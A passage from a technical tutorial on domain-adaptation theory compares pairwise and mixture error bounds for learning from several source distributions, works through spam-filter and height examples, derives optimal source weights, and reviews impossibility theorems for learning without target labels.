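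Crammer and colleagues' bound is close to a special case of the pairwise theorem. If all sources have the target's input distribution, the distances are 0, and if the weights equal the sample shares, W is 1. The pairwise bound then consists of the best target error, a sampling term and twice the weighted average of the λⱼ. Instead of λⱼ, Crammer and colleagues use the disagreement between the labelling functions of source and target, which equals λⱼ when the target's labelling function belongs to H.

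### Neither theorem is always better

The theorems differ only in the distance and the joint error. The mixture theorem never has the larger distance. For any region B,

|Pr_{D_α}[B] − Pr_{D_T}[B]| ≤ Σⱼ αⱼ |Pr_{Dⱼ}[B] − Pr_{D_T}[B]|,

and taking the largest gap over disagreement regions gives d_HΔH(D_α, D_T) ≤ Σⱼ αⱼ d_HΔH(Dⱼ, D_T). If one source has too many messages in a region and another has too few, the differences cancel in the mixture, whereas the pairwise theorem adds them.

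However, the joint error in the mixture theorem, γ_α, is always at least Σⱼ αⱼλⱼ. In γ_α the same classifier is used for all sources, whereas each λⱼ can use a different one, and the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima.

This example shows how much a mixture can gain when two source inboxes cover different parts of the target's mail. Suppose a program gives each message a suspicion score, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 in the low-score inbox, between 1 and 2 in the high-score inbox, and between 0 and 2 in the new user's inbox. All three users regard messages with a score of at least 0.9 as spam, and H consists of threshold filters. The filter with threshold 0.9 makes no errors in any inbox, so λ is 0 for both sources and γ_α is 0 for all weights.

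The interval from 0 to 1 contains all of the low-score inbox and half of the new user's mail. This gap of ½ is the largest for any interval, and the distance is twice the gap, so the distance is 1. The high-score inbox is also at distance 1 from the target. The pairwise theorem therefore adds 1 to the limit whatever the weights are, so the limit is vacuous. With equal weights, the mixture of the two inboxes is identical to the new user's inbox, so the mixture theorem adds nothing, and only the sampling term separates ĥ from a perfect filter.

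Training on the high-score inbox alone can produce a poor filter. All its messages are spam, so every threshold from 0 to 1 has a training error of 0. If the learner returns threshold 0, the filter flags everything and is wrong on the 45 per cent of the new user's messages with scores below 0.9. The one-source inequality limits its target error to 0 + ½ + 0 = 0.5, which is close to the actual error of 0.45.

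The low-score inbox has the same distance and the same joint error, so both theorems give it the same bound as the high-score inbox at the same sample size. But the low-score inbox contains the boundary at 0.9, so with enough of its messages, the learner finds a threshold close to 0.9 and has a target error near 0 without using the other inbox.

The pairwise theorem can give the better bound when the sources disagree about labels. Suppose the share of suspicious words is uniform between 0 and 1 for every user. One source user labels messages as spam when the share is at least 0.4, and another when it is at least 0.6. The new user agrees with both below 0.4 and above 0.6, but labels messages in between at random, half of them as spam. Every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 then has a target error of 0.1. For each source, one of these thresholds also has a source error of 0, so both λⱼ are 0.1. No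 threshold has zero error on both sources, and with equal weights the mixture joint error is 0.2. All distances are 0, so the pairwise theorem adds 0.2 and the mixture theorem adds 0.4.

Ben-David and colleagues remark that the pairwise label term can, somewhat surprisingly, be small even when no single classifier works well for all heavily weighted sources. There is a limit to this. The mixture joint error is at most ε_T(h*_T) + ε_α(h*_T), and the pairwise gap inequality limits the weighted source error of h*_T. Together they give

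γ_α ≤ 2ε_T(h*_T) + Σⱼ αⱼ ( λⱼ + ½ d_HΔH(Dⱼ, D_T) ).

If H contains a nearly perfect target classifier and all the pairwise terms are small, that classifier also does well on the weighted sources. So if the sources conflict strongly even though the λⱼ are small, the target must be hard for H or some source must be far from the target.

### Predicting gender from height

The choice of theorem also affects which weights look best. Blitzer and colleagues illustrate their mixture theorem with the height example from the first section, where women make up 75 per cent of the training data and half of the target population. The women and the men can serve as two sources, each with only one label. We can model their heights as normal distributions with means of 163 cm for women and 177 cm for men and a standard deviation of 7 cm. H contains classifiers that predict "man" above a height threshold.

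If every example counts the same, the learned boundary approaches 173.8 cm with enough data, and the target error is 19.3 per cent. If the men and the women get equal total weight, the boundary is 170 cm and the error is 15.9 per cent, the lowest that any threshold can reach. Equal weights raise W from 1 to 1.33, so the sampling term grows by about 15 per cent.

| Quantity | Weights 0.75 and 0.25 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
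|---|---|---|
| Actual target error | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Pairwise: average distance | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Pairwise: average joint error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mixture: distance | 0.34 | 0 |
| Mixture: joint error | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Apart from the sampling term, the mixture theorem adds 0.95 for the sample shares and 0.63 for equal weights. With enough data, minimising its bound therefore selects equal weights, which lead to the better classifier. The two sources are equally far from the target and have the same joint error with it, so the distance and joint-error terms of the pairwise theorem do not depend on the weights. Only its sampling term does, and that is smallest for the sample shares, so minimising the pairwise bound would select the worse classifier.

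### Routes that lose less

With equal weights, the mixture of women and men in this example matches the target in both heights and labels. But the mixture theorem only bounds the target error by 0.79 plus the sampling term, and 0.79 is five times the actual error of 0.16. The factor of 5 arises because the joint error γ_α is twice the best error when source and target are identical, and the theorem adds 2γ_α to the best error. The pairwise theorem has the same factor when all domains are identical.

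Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, derive a one-source version that loses less. The one-source proof works for any classifier in H in the role of h*, so they use the best target classifier h*_T. They then use the fact that ĥ has the lowest training error on the source to compare it directly with h*_T there. Writing c for the sampling margin on the source, the result is

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h*_T) + 2ε_S(h*_T) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + 2c.

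This bound includes half the distance, whereas Theorems 4 and 5 include the full distance because their proofs go from target error to source error and back, adding half the distance each time. Feng and Tian point out that the best error is still multiplied by 3 when the sources and target are identical. Crammer and colleagues compare the labelling functions directly rather than through a classifier in H, and their factor is 1, but their result only covers sources with the same input distribution as the target.

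The same shortcut works for the mixture. If h* is the classifier that attains γ_α, its weighted source error is at most γ_α, and so

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ 2γ_α + ½ d_HΔH(D_α, D_T) + 2c_α.

This limit is lower than the one in Theorem 5 by the best target error plus half the distance. For a learner that trains only on the high-score inbox, it is 0.5 plus the sampling term, while the limit in Theorem 5 is 1 plus the same term.

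If the new user has marked some messages, the target is one of the sources. Its gap from itself is 0, so the proof can leave it out of G. With one other source and a weight of α on the target's own messages, the gap becomes (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ), as in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem for combined source and target data. They write that Theorem 5 reduces to that theorem in this case. The distance is multiplied by 1 − α in both, but γ_α as defined still includes errors on the target's own messages. If all the weight is on the target, Theorem 5 still has the factor of 5, while the theorem for combined data gives the ordinary single-distribution guarantee.

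### Two inconsistencies in the 2010 paper

The body and the appendix of the 2010 paper give different sampling terms. The body uses the expression

√W · √( (d ln(2m) − ln δ) / (2m) ),

and the appendix uses

√W · √( (2d ln(2(m + 1)) + ln(4/δ)) / m ).

The factors in front also differ, and they are swapped between the two theorems. The values below are for threshold filters and 10,000 labelled messages, with δ = 0.05 and each source weighted by its share of the sample.

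| Theorem | Body: factor and value | Appendix: factor and value |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 4 (pairwise) | 2, giving 0.05 | 4, giving 0.20 |
| Theorem 5 (mixture) | 4, giving 0.10 | 2, giving 0.10 |

The proof gives a factor of 4 with the appendix's expression, because it uses the margin c_α twice and c_α contains a factor of 2. The factor in Theorem 5 should also be 4, since the appendix proves that theorem by changing only the gap G. The smaller expression in the body goes back to the 2007 paper. It is nearly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a list of (2m)^d classifiers fixed before anyone draws the messages. But the labellings that H can produce depend on the messages, and handling this by comparison with a second sample makes the margin larger.

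Crammer and colleagues' version of the convergence result has 2 ln(4/δ) where the appendix has ln(4/δ). This would make the sampling term in the table 0.22 instead of 0.20. The difference hardly matters for a rich class, because the term with d is then much larger than the term with δ.

The other inconsistency is in the margin for estimated distances, where Ben-David and colleagues replace the VC dimension d by 2d. They argue that a network of linear thresholds with two hidden units can represent the disagreement of two classifiers, which applies to linear classifiers, although the theorem is about any class H. The general case follows from a counting argument that Dvir and Moran (2018) describe as a simple corollary in *A Sauer-Shelah-Perles Lemma for Sumsets*. If H can label n messages in K ways, there are at most K² pairs of labellings and so at most K² patterns of disagreement. K grows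 no faster than n^d, so K² grows no faster than n^(2d), and with n = 2m′ unlabelled messages its logarithm gives the same 2d ln(2m′). With ten messages, for example, threshold filters can produce 11 labellings and 56 patterns of disagreement, well below the limit of 11² = 121.

### What the theorems promise

Both theorems compare the learned classifier with the best target classifier in H. If that best classifier is wrong on 30 per cent of the new user's messages, neither theorem can guarantee an error below 30 per cent. Both also assume that training finds the classifier with the lowest weighted training error, which is computationally hard for linear classifiers. If training stops at a classifier whose weighted training error is η above the minimum, η must be added to the right-hand side of line 3 of the proof and to the final bound.

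The weights must not depend on the labelled messages. A provider who tries many weightings and keeps the one that looks best on those messages may have picked one whose training error is low by chance. Blitzer and colleagues note that a union bound over the weightings corrects for this and adds a logarithmic term. For 1,000 candidate weightings, ln(4/δ) becomes ln(4,000/δ). In the threshold example with weights close to the sample shares, this raises the sampling term from 0.20 to 0.22, so searching over a moderate number of weightings loosens the bound only slightly.

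The distances and joint errors are harder to handle. Theorems 4 and 5 contain the true distances, so a learner who estimates them must add a further margin for each estimate. The joint errors remain unknown, and their contribution to the bound depends on the weights. *Scaling Unsupervised Multi-Source Federated Domain Adaptation through Group-Wise Discrepancy Minimization* (2025) uses a weighted sum of one-source bounds for sources that train a model without pooling their data. It concludes that, because of this dependence, one cannot find the best weights or the best single source by minimising the bound directly. It reduces the distances instead, which requires no target labels. So anyone who chooses weights from the bound has to make an assumption about the joint errors, usually that they are small enough to ignore.

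Each theorem gives only an upper limit on the target error. A small limit guarantees a low error, provided that the joint error really is small, but training can still succeed when the limit is large. With the low-score inbox as the only source, for example, the limit is above 1, yet the learned filter is nearly perfect. Whether a learner can succeed without target labels when the distance or the joint error is large is a separate question, and answering it requires proofs about all possible learners.

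## How the bound says to weight the sources

The pairwise theorem (Theorem 4) has one term that is smallest when every example has equal weight and another that is smallest when the weight is on the sources most like the target. Minimising their sum over the source weights α gives the weight for each source, which is zero for any source that should be left out.

Write mⱼ for the number of labelled examples from source j, and define its gap as

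Aⱼ = λⱼ + ½ d_HΔH(Dⱼ, D_T).

No classifier's error on source j differs from its target error by more than Aⱼ. Let C = 4 · (2d ln(2(m + 1)) + ln(4/δ)), which depends mainly on the richness of H and only slightly on the total number of examples m. Because W/m equals the sum of αⱼ²/mⱼ, Theorem 4 limits the excess target error, ε_T(ĥ) − ε_T(h*_T), to 2F(α), where

F(α) = √( C · Σⱼ αⱼ²/mⱼ ) + Σⱼ αⱼAⱼ.

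The first term is smallest when each source's weight equals its share of the samples, and the second is smallest when all the weight is on the source with the smallest gap.

### The weights that minimise the bound

Ben-David and colleagues worked out the best weights for one source plus some labelled target data. The calculation for any number of sources is short. Write (x)₊ for x if x is positive and for 0 otherwise. As ν rises from the smallest gap, the sum of mⱼ(ν − Aⱼ)₊² over the sources grows from 0 without limit, so exactly one value of ν satisfies

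Σⱼ mⱼ(ν − Aⱼ)₊² = C.

For this ν and any source weights α,

1. ν − Σⱼ αⱼAⱼ = Σⱼ αⱼ(ν − Aⱼ)
2. ≤ Σⱼ αⱼ(ν − Aⱼ)₊
3. ≤ √( Σⱼ αⱼ²/mⱼ ) · √( Σⱼ mⱼ(ν − Aⱼ)₊² )
4. = √( C · Σⱼ αⱼ²/mⱼ ).

Line 1 holds because the weights sum to one. Line 3 is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for the numbers αⱼ/√mⱼ and √mⱼ(ν − Aⱼ)₊, and line 4 uses the definition of ν. Moving the sum of αⱼAⱼ to the right-hand side gives ν ≤ F(α), so no choice of weights brings F below ν. The two sides are equal when

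αⱼ is proportional to mⱼ(ν − Aⱼ)₊.

With these weights, the excess target error is at most 2ν.

A source with a gap of ν or more gets no weight, and each example from any other source is weighted in proportion to ν minus that source's gap. Adding a new source improves the bound exactly when its gap is below the current ν, because it then adds a positive term to the sum, and ν must fall to bring the sum back to C. The same holds for adding examples from an existing source.

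### Three sources

Whether a source is worth adding depends on which other sources the learner already has. Suppose three sources have gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, each supplies 10,000 examples, and C is 1,600. With the first source alone, 10,000(ν − 0.05)² = 1,600, so ν is 0.45. The second source has a gap below 0.45 and therefore helps. With both, ν falls to 0.357, and the weights are 0.54 and 0.46. The third source then gets zero weight because its gap of 0.40 is above 0.357. Added to the first source alone, it would have helped slightly, lowering ν from 0.45 to 0.447 with a weight of 0.11.

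The number of examples matters as much as the gaps:

| Examples per source | Best weights for gaps 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 | ν | F with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40, 0.37, 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 0.49, 0.43, 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.54, 0.46, 0 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.65, 0.35, 0 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

When examples are scarce, the best weights are close to equal. With a million examples from each source, only the nearest source gets any weight. The second source gets none once the first supplies 640,000 examples, however many the second has, because ν is then 0.10 without the second source. More data from the first source can lower ν further, but never below that source's gap of 0.05, so the limit on the excess error stays above 0.10.

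Choosing the right sources matters more than setting their weights precisely. With 10,000 examples per source, equal weights on the first two sources give F = 0.358, compared with 0.357 for the best weights. Weighting all three sources equally raises F to 0.41, and using only the first raises it to 0.45.

The three users from the spam example have 500, 1,500 and 8,000 marked messages. With the same gaps and the same C, ν is 0.72 and the source weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The shop owner's mail gets two thirds of the weight despite having the largest gap, because the other two users have so little mail. Each message from the first user counts about twice as much as one from the shop owner. For threshold filters, which have a VC dimension of 1, C is only about 97. With the same gaps, ν is then 0.31 and the shop owner's mail gets no weight, because a simple class needs fewer examples and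 so gains less from a distant source.

The value 1,600 for C is close to the 1,601 that Ben-David and colleagues used, which is the VC dimension of linear classifiers on 1,600 word counts. They left out the logarithm. With all the constants of Theorem 4, C would be about 141,000 for the three sources with 10,000 examples each. The weights would then be 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and ν would be 2.3, which makes the guarantee vacuous. Loose constants therefore weaken the guarantee and also push the weights towards equality, because they exaggerate the danger of a small sample. Anyone who uses the rule has to choose C by judgement or by testing.

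Even the smaller C gives a weak guarantee at 10,000 examples per source. It allows an excess error of up to 2 × 0.357, or 71 per cent, while random guessing has an error of 50 per cent. The rule is more useful for comparing sources than for predicting the error.

### When the new user has marked some messages

The same rule covers labelled target examples if we treat them as a source with a gap of 0. Suppose there are m_T of them, and m_S examples from one other source with gap A. The target examples alone give ν = √(C/m_T), so the other source helps only if A is below this value, that is, if m_T is below C/A². Once the new user has marked C/A² messages, the best weight for the other source is zero, however large m_S is.

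For smaller m_T, solving the equation for ν gives the formula of Ben-David and colleagues for the weight on the target examples:

α* = m_T/(m_T + m_S) · ( 1 + m_S / √( D²(m_S + m_T) − m_S m_T ) ), where D² = C/A².

They illustrate it with C = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values that resemble their product-review data. D² is then about 3,130. The formula gives these weights on the target examples:

| Labelled target examples | 10,000 source examples | 1,000,000 source examples |
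|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 3,000 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 3,200 | 1 | 1 |

With 1,000 target and 10,000 source examples, the target makes up 9 per cent of the data but gets 27 per cent of the weight. When m_T is just below 3,130, the target's weight depends heavily on the amount of source data. As m_S grows without limit, that weight falls to 0 for any m_T below 3,130, but it is 1 for any m_T above it.

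The two choices have the same bound at the switch, so this jump matters less than it seems to. That bound is 2 × 0.715 = 1.43, which is above 1, so it guarantees nothing for either choice. The theorem implies that there is a switch, but the figure of 3,130 target examples depends on the simplified constant. With all the theorem's constants, the switch would be at more than 300,000.

As long as m_T is below D², Ben-David and colleagues' formula gives an α* less than 1 for any positive number of source examples, so even a very small source gets a small, nonzero weight. They also describe a second threshold, below which there are too few source examples to justify using them, but the formula contains no such threshold.

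### The unknown part of the gap

The gaps contain the joint errors λⱼ, which the learner cannot estimate without target labels. But these errors affect the weights only through their differences between sources, so the learner can ignore even large joint errors if they are equal. A joint error shared by every source raises ν by the same amount, leaving the differences ν − Aⱼ and the weights unchanged. The same is true of the error margin for estimated divergences when all the unlabelled samples have the same size.

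Leaving out the joint errors can do harm if they differ between sources, and the difference can't be detected from unlabelled mail. Suppose the gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 in the three-source example contain only the divergences, and the second user disagrees with the new user so often that their joint error is 0.40. The true gap of the second source is then 0.50, but the rule still gives it a weight of 0.46. With these weights F is 0.54, compared with 0.45 for the first source alone.

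When some target examples have labels, a joint error that is the same for every source no longer cancels, because the target's own gap is 0. Doubling A from 0.715 to 1.43 would lower the switch point from 3,130 to about 780 examples.

Because the rule minimises the bound in the pairwise theorem, it also ignores how sources can complement each other, as the women and the men do in the height example. The bound in the mixture theorem accounts for this, but its distance term has no simple formula in terms of α. Ben-David and colleagues suggested methods that choose weights by minimising the mixture bound for future work.

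A few target labels don't always settle which source is nearer. Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, study this problem for estimating the d parameters of a model rather than for classification. The target has n₀ examples and each source has n. They compare a learner with an ideal one that knows limits on how far each source's parameters lie from the target's. The ideal learner pools the target with the best subset of sources and counts every example in the pool equally. With a single source, the real learner can match it up to logarithmic factors. With two or more (a fixed number), the real learner's squared error can be larger by a factor of order

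max( n/(d·n₀), 1 ),

and no method can avoid this.

The proof compares two situations with identical source data. The two sources have parameters g₁ < g₂ along one direction. The target's parameter is 0 in one situation, so the first source is nearer, and g₁ + g₂ in the other, so the second is nearer. Only the n₀ target examples can distinguish the two situations, and they cannot do so reliably if g₁ and g₂ are small compared with the noise in the target estimate. A learner who knew which source was nearer could use it and benefit from all its n examples.

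With 10 model parameters, 100 target examples and 100,000 examples per source, the factor is of order 100. With 1,600 parameters and 500 target examples, it exceeds 1 only when each source has more than 800,000 examples. Not knowing the order therefore does the most harm for small models with very large sources.

### Weights chosen from the labelled data

Theorem 4 requires the weights to be independent of the labelled sample. The rule meets this requirement if the learner estimates the divergences from separate unlabelled messages and makes an assumption about the joint errors. A learner who adjusts the weights after seeing the training errors must correct the bound to cover every weighting considered.

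The correction is small when there are few sources. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data*, note that every weighting of p sources is within a total difference of ε of some weighting in a grid of at most (p/ε)^(p−1). For three sources and ε = 0.01, the grid has at most 90,000 weightings, and allowing for all of them raises the sampling term in the earlier threshold example from 0.20 to 0.24. The grid grows quickly with the number of sources, which is a problem for mixture weights in language-model training.

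The same paper uses the grid to avoid estimating gaps. The learner trains one classifier for each weighting and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on m₀ labelled target examples. This adds an error of order √(p/m₀), up to logarithmic factors, to what the learner could guarantee if it knew the best weighting. The paper also proves that no method can avoid an error of this order in the worst case. Training on the target examples alone has an error term of order √(d/m₀). With three sources (p = 3), a VC dimension of d = 1,601 and 1,000 labelled target examples, √(p/m₀) is 0.05 and √(d/m₀) is 1.3. A labelled sample that is far too small to train a classifier can therefore be enough to choose between weightings.

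The correction becomes much larger when every example has its own weight. Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Best-Effort Adaptation*, prove a bound for fixed example weights and point out that it "cannot be used to choose" them. Searching a grid of weightings doesn't help, because the logarithm of the grid's size grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the error margin doesn't shrink as examples are added. Awasthi and colleagues instead prove a bound that holds for all weightings near a reference weighting chosen in advance. This bound includes a term at least five times the total change from the reference. If the reference puts equal weight on all labelled target examples, moving 5 per cent of the weight to source examples is a total change of 0.1, which adds at least 0.5 to the bound on an error that lies between 0 and 1. They therefore use the bound as a template for a training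 objective and tune the coefficients of its terms.

Another option is to restrict the weights to a simple family. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a parameter θ to determine the weights of all source examples. Its bound holds for every θ in a fixed set at once, so it stays valid when the learner picks θ from the data, including the source labels. The main sampling term depends on the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be as reliable as the weighted sample. A smaller term depends on the largest individual weight, and a separate term accounts for error in estimating the weights.

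### Domain Aggregation Networks

Wen, Greiner and Schuurmans (2019), in *Domain Aggregation Networks for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, built a cut-off rule of this kind into the training of a neural network. Their bound applies to a given classifier h and sources with n examples each. They simplify it to

Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ + τ · √( Σⱼ αⱼ² ),

where gⱼ is the training loss of h on source j plus the estimated discrepancy between that source and the target. The best weights are proportional to (ν − gⱼ)₊, with ν chosen so that the squares of these numbers sum to τ². This is the rule from Theorem 4 with τ = √(C/n) and gⱼ in place of Aⱼ.

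The training loss appears in gⱼ because the bound concerns the target error of a particular classifier, so a source that the network fits badly gets less weight. Wen and colleagues omit a term similar to the joint error, saying that removing it made no significant difference in practice, and they choose τ by cross-validation. The network recalculates the weights throughout training. It also learns features that make each source hard to distinguish from the target, so the discrepancies change. Wen and colleagues' theorem assumes weights fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover the weights the network calculates.

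Wen and colleagues tested their method on four collections of digit images, using each in turn as the target and the other three as sources, with 20,000 labelled images per source. Average accuracy over 20 runs was 83.4 per cent, compared with 77.7 per cent for ordinary training on the pooled sources and 81.1 per cent for the best competing method. Training on labelled target images reached 94.5 per cent. On Amazon reviews of four types of product, they report 83.6 per cent for their method, 82.6 per cent for pooling, and 83.6 per cent for a competitor that also compares the sources with each other.

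Leaving sources out probably contributed little to the gain on digits. The chosen τ there was 10, and at this value a source whose gⱼ is larger by 1 than that of the other two still gets 29 per cent of the weight. On the reviews τ was about 1.1, and a source with the same difference in gⱼ would get no weight. Treating each source separately may explain much of the gain on digits, because an adversarial method that compared the target with the pooled sources did no better than ordinary pooling, at 77.6 per cent.

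### When bias counts only as a square

Two later papers reach a different conclusion about distant sources. Both assume some labelled target data and describe source and target by the same parametric model with different parameters, θ₁ and θ₀. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true target distribution and the learned one, which corresponds to the log-loss used to train most classifiers. With N₀ target examples, n source examples and a weight of w on each source example, the expected error for a single parameter is approximately

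½ · ( (N₀ + w²n) + w²n²t ) / (N₀ + wn)², where t = J(θ₀)(θ₁ − θ₀)².

J is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the data distribution changes with the parameter. The part with t is the bias from using the wrong source, and the rest is sampling noise.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Data Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, fix w at 1 and ask how many source examples to use. If N₀t is at most 0.5, the answer is all of them. Otherwise it is N₀/(2N₀t − 1), or all of them if the source has fewer. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, choose the weight as well. For a source with N examples, they prove that using all of them is optimal and that the best weight is

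w* = 1/(1 + tN).

With this weight, the source is worth N/(1 + tN) additional target examples. This number always increases with N but never exceeds 1/t.

This example uses 1,000 target examples, 10,000 source examples and t = 0.001. The last column shows how many target examples would lead to the same error without any source examples.

| Training data | Source examples | Weight of each | Equivalent target examples |
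|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | – | 1,000 |
| All source data, unweighted | 10,000 | 1 | 1,090 |
| Best number (2025) | 1,000 | 1 | 1,333 |
| Best weight (2026) | 10,000 | 0.09 | 1,909 |

Using all of the source data at a low weight is better than discarding nine tenths of it, and both are better than using all of it at full weight.

By contrast, the rule from Theorem 4 gives some sources no weight. Both results can hold because they come from minimising different quantities. Suppose the learner starts with all the weight on target data and moves a small share α to a source. In the formula of the 2025 and 2026 papers, this reduces sampling noise in proportion to α but adds only α²t/2 of bias, so for small enough α the move always helps, however distant the source. In Theorem 4, the sampling term also falls in proportion to α, at a rate of √(C/m_T), but the gap adds αA. The move therefore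 helps only if A is below √(C/m_T), which is the condition behind the switch at 3,130 examples.

The square comes from the shape of the log-loss. Near the best parameters the expected loss is almost flat, so a small shift in the estimate raises it only slightly. The 2026 theorem relies on this by assuming that the source parameters lie within a distance of order 1/√N₀ of the target's, and it calculates the best weight from the true parameters. Theorem 4 needs neither the closeness assumption nor the true parameters, but it has to allow for the worst case, in which errors grow in proportion to the weight on the source. A zero weight from Theorem 4 therefore means that the source cannot improve this guarantee, though it may still improve the classifier.

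With several sources, even the 2026 theory can give some of them no weight. For one parameter, let δⱼ = √J(θ₀) · (θⱼ − θ₀) be the offset of source j, which is positive or negative depending on the direction. The best shares αⱼ of the total source weight minimise

Σⱼ αⱼ²/Nⱼ + ( Σⱼ αⱼδⱼ )².

Suppose the first source has 10,000 examples and an offset of 0.02. A second source with an offset of 0.025 or more in the same direction gets no weight, whatever its size. The theorem that using all examples is optimal still holds, because examples with zero weight do no harm. But if the second source also has 10,000 examples and its offset is −0.03, the two biases nearly cancel. The best weights are 0.59 for the first source and 0.41 for the second, and together the sources are as useful as about 19,300 target examples, compared with 2,000 for the first source alone. The pairwise theorem cannot account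 for this cancellation.

### Accuracy with few target labels

Both papers turn their formulas into methods for training image classifiers and test them on two datasets. DomainNet has six kinds of images, including photographs and sketches, in 345 categories, and Office-Home has four kinds in 65 categories. In each test, one kind of image is the target, with ten labelled examples per category, and the others are the sources. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, all with the same type of network.

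| Training | DomainNet | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Target examples only | 16.7 | 45.2 |
| Best single source | 48.0 | 72.3 |
| All sources and target, unweighted | 54.3 | 77.2 |
| Best number of source examples (2025) | 55.8 | 78.2 |
| Best source weights (2026) | 57.1 | 79.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the sources rather than from weighting them. On DomainNet, unweighted pooling raises accuracy by 37.6 percentage points over training on the target examples alone, and the best source weights add another 2.8 points. With a larger network and a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, the 2026 method reaches 82.4 per cent on Office-Home, compared with 82.3 for the 2025 method and 81.1 for unweighted pooling.

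The 2025 method shortens training by leaving data out. Zhang and colleagues report that on DomainNet it used 47.85 per cent fewer examples and 35.19 per cent less training time than unweighted pooling, averaged over different numbers of target labels. The 2026 method took about as long as pooling.

The formulas need the target's parameters, which cannot be estimated well from ten examples per category. The 2026 method therefore trains a model on target data alone, calculates weights from it, and then updates the model and the weights in turn. Weights based on a poor estimate of the target can be worse than no weighting. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the weights only once, accuracy on Office-Home was 75.7 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for unweighted pooling.

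## Proofs of what no learner can guarantee without target labels

The distance and joint-error terms of the bound come from proofs about learners that minimise a weighted training error and use the target's unlabelled mail only to estimate distances. A cleverer learner might make better use of that mail and do well even when one of the terms is large. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no learner can guarantee this, even under covariate shift. They consider one source and one target, and prove two theorems:

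- Covariate shift and a small joint error λ do not suffice if the distance between the domains is large.
- Covariate shift and a small HΔH-divergence do not suffice if λ is large.

In each case, for every learner and every sample size, there is a labelling rule for which the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This happens even though H contains a classifier with zero target error in the constructions below. The theorem about small distances holds for every class with a finite VC dimension on an infinite input space. The theorem about small λ requires H to contain classifiers with nested regions, such as threshold filters.

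### Interleaved points

Suppose a program gives each message a whole-number score from 1 to 2n. The source user's messages have only odd scores and the new user's have only even ones, with each score equally common. The source user considers all their mail legitimate (label 0), and the new user considers all theirs spam (label 1). H consists of threshold filters.

No score occurs in both inboxes, so both users fit a single rule that odd scores are legitimate and even scores are spam. Covariate shift therefore holds. In any interval of scores, the numbers of odd and even scores differ by at most one. The largest gap between the two inboxes' probabilities for an interval is therefore 1/n, so the distance is 2/n.

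A filter whose lowest flagged score is even flags k even scores and k − 1 odd ones. Its target error is (n − k)/n and its source error is (k − 1)/n, which add up to 1 − 1/n. For every other filter the sum is 1, so λ is 1 − 1/n. With n = 1,000, the distance is 0.002 and λ is 0.999. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give these values only roughly. For the case they draw, with six points per user, they put the distance at 0.09 and λ at 0.91, but the definitions give 0.33 and 0.83.

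A filter that flags nothing has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. The one-source bound limits its target error to 0 + 1/n + (1 − 1/n) = 1, so the bound is exact here.

### Two targets that produce the same data

The example so far shows failure only for learners that apply the source labels to the target. A learner that reversed them would succeed. To cover every learner, the proof adds another possible target, the agreeing user, who receives the same even-scored mail as the original target, the disagreeing user, but considers all of it legitimate. Covariate shift holds for both because neither shares any score with the source user.

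The learner sees odd-scored messages marked as legitimate and even-scored messages with no marks. These data have the same distribution whichever user is the target. Whatever classifier the learner returns, each target message it flags is a mistake for the agreeing user, and each one it passes is a mistake for the disagreeing user. The two target errors therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. This is true for every sample, so the two users' probabilities of an error of at least 1/2 add up to at least 1. One of these probabilities must then be at least 1/2, which proves the theorem. More data of the same kind can't help, but a single message marked by the new user would show which of the two users is the target.

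For the agreeing user, λ is 0, and ordinary training on the source finds a perfect or nearly perfect filter. The theorem shows that no learner is guaranteed to succeed on both targets, but a learner can still succeed on one, as this one does. It also confirms that we cannot tell from unlabelled data whether λ is small.

Real inboxes may overlap, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that giving the missing points a very small probability would not change their examples. This holds as long as the labelled sample is not too large. If one in a million of the source user's messages has an even score, 10,000 labelled messages have only a 1 per cent chance of containing one. They add that realistic input spaces are much larger than the samples, so the source and target samples rarely share a point. Any labels on the two samples are then consistent with covariate shift, so the assumption tells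 the learner very little.

### Reweighting that succeeds and fails on the same data

A learner can try to use the target's unlabelled mail by giving more weight to source messages that resemble it. Mansour and colleagues proposed weighting the source examples to make their sample as close as possible to the target sample. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues tested this idea with a pair of examples.

Suppose the source user's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and this user regards messages scoring from 0.1 to 0.3 as legitimate and all others as spam. The new user's scores are uniform between 0 and 0.1. Ordinary training finds a threshold near 0.3, which misclassifies only the source messages below 0.1, or 10 per cent of the total. Reweighting puts all the weight on those messages. They are all spam, so the learner lowers the threshold to about 0 and flags everything. The table shows the results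 with unlimited data for two possible new users, one who regards all their mail as spam and one who regards it all as legitimate.

| Quantity | New user's mail is all spam | New user's mail is all legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before reweighting | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Distance after reweighting | 0 | 0 |
| Joint error before reweighting | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Joint error after reweighting | 0 | 1 |
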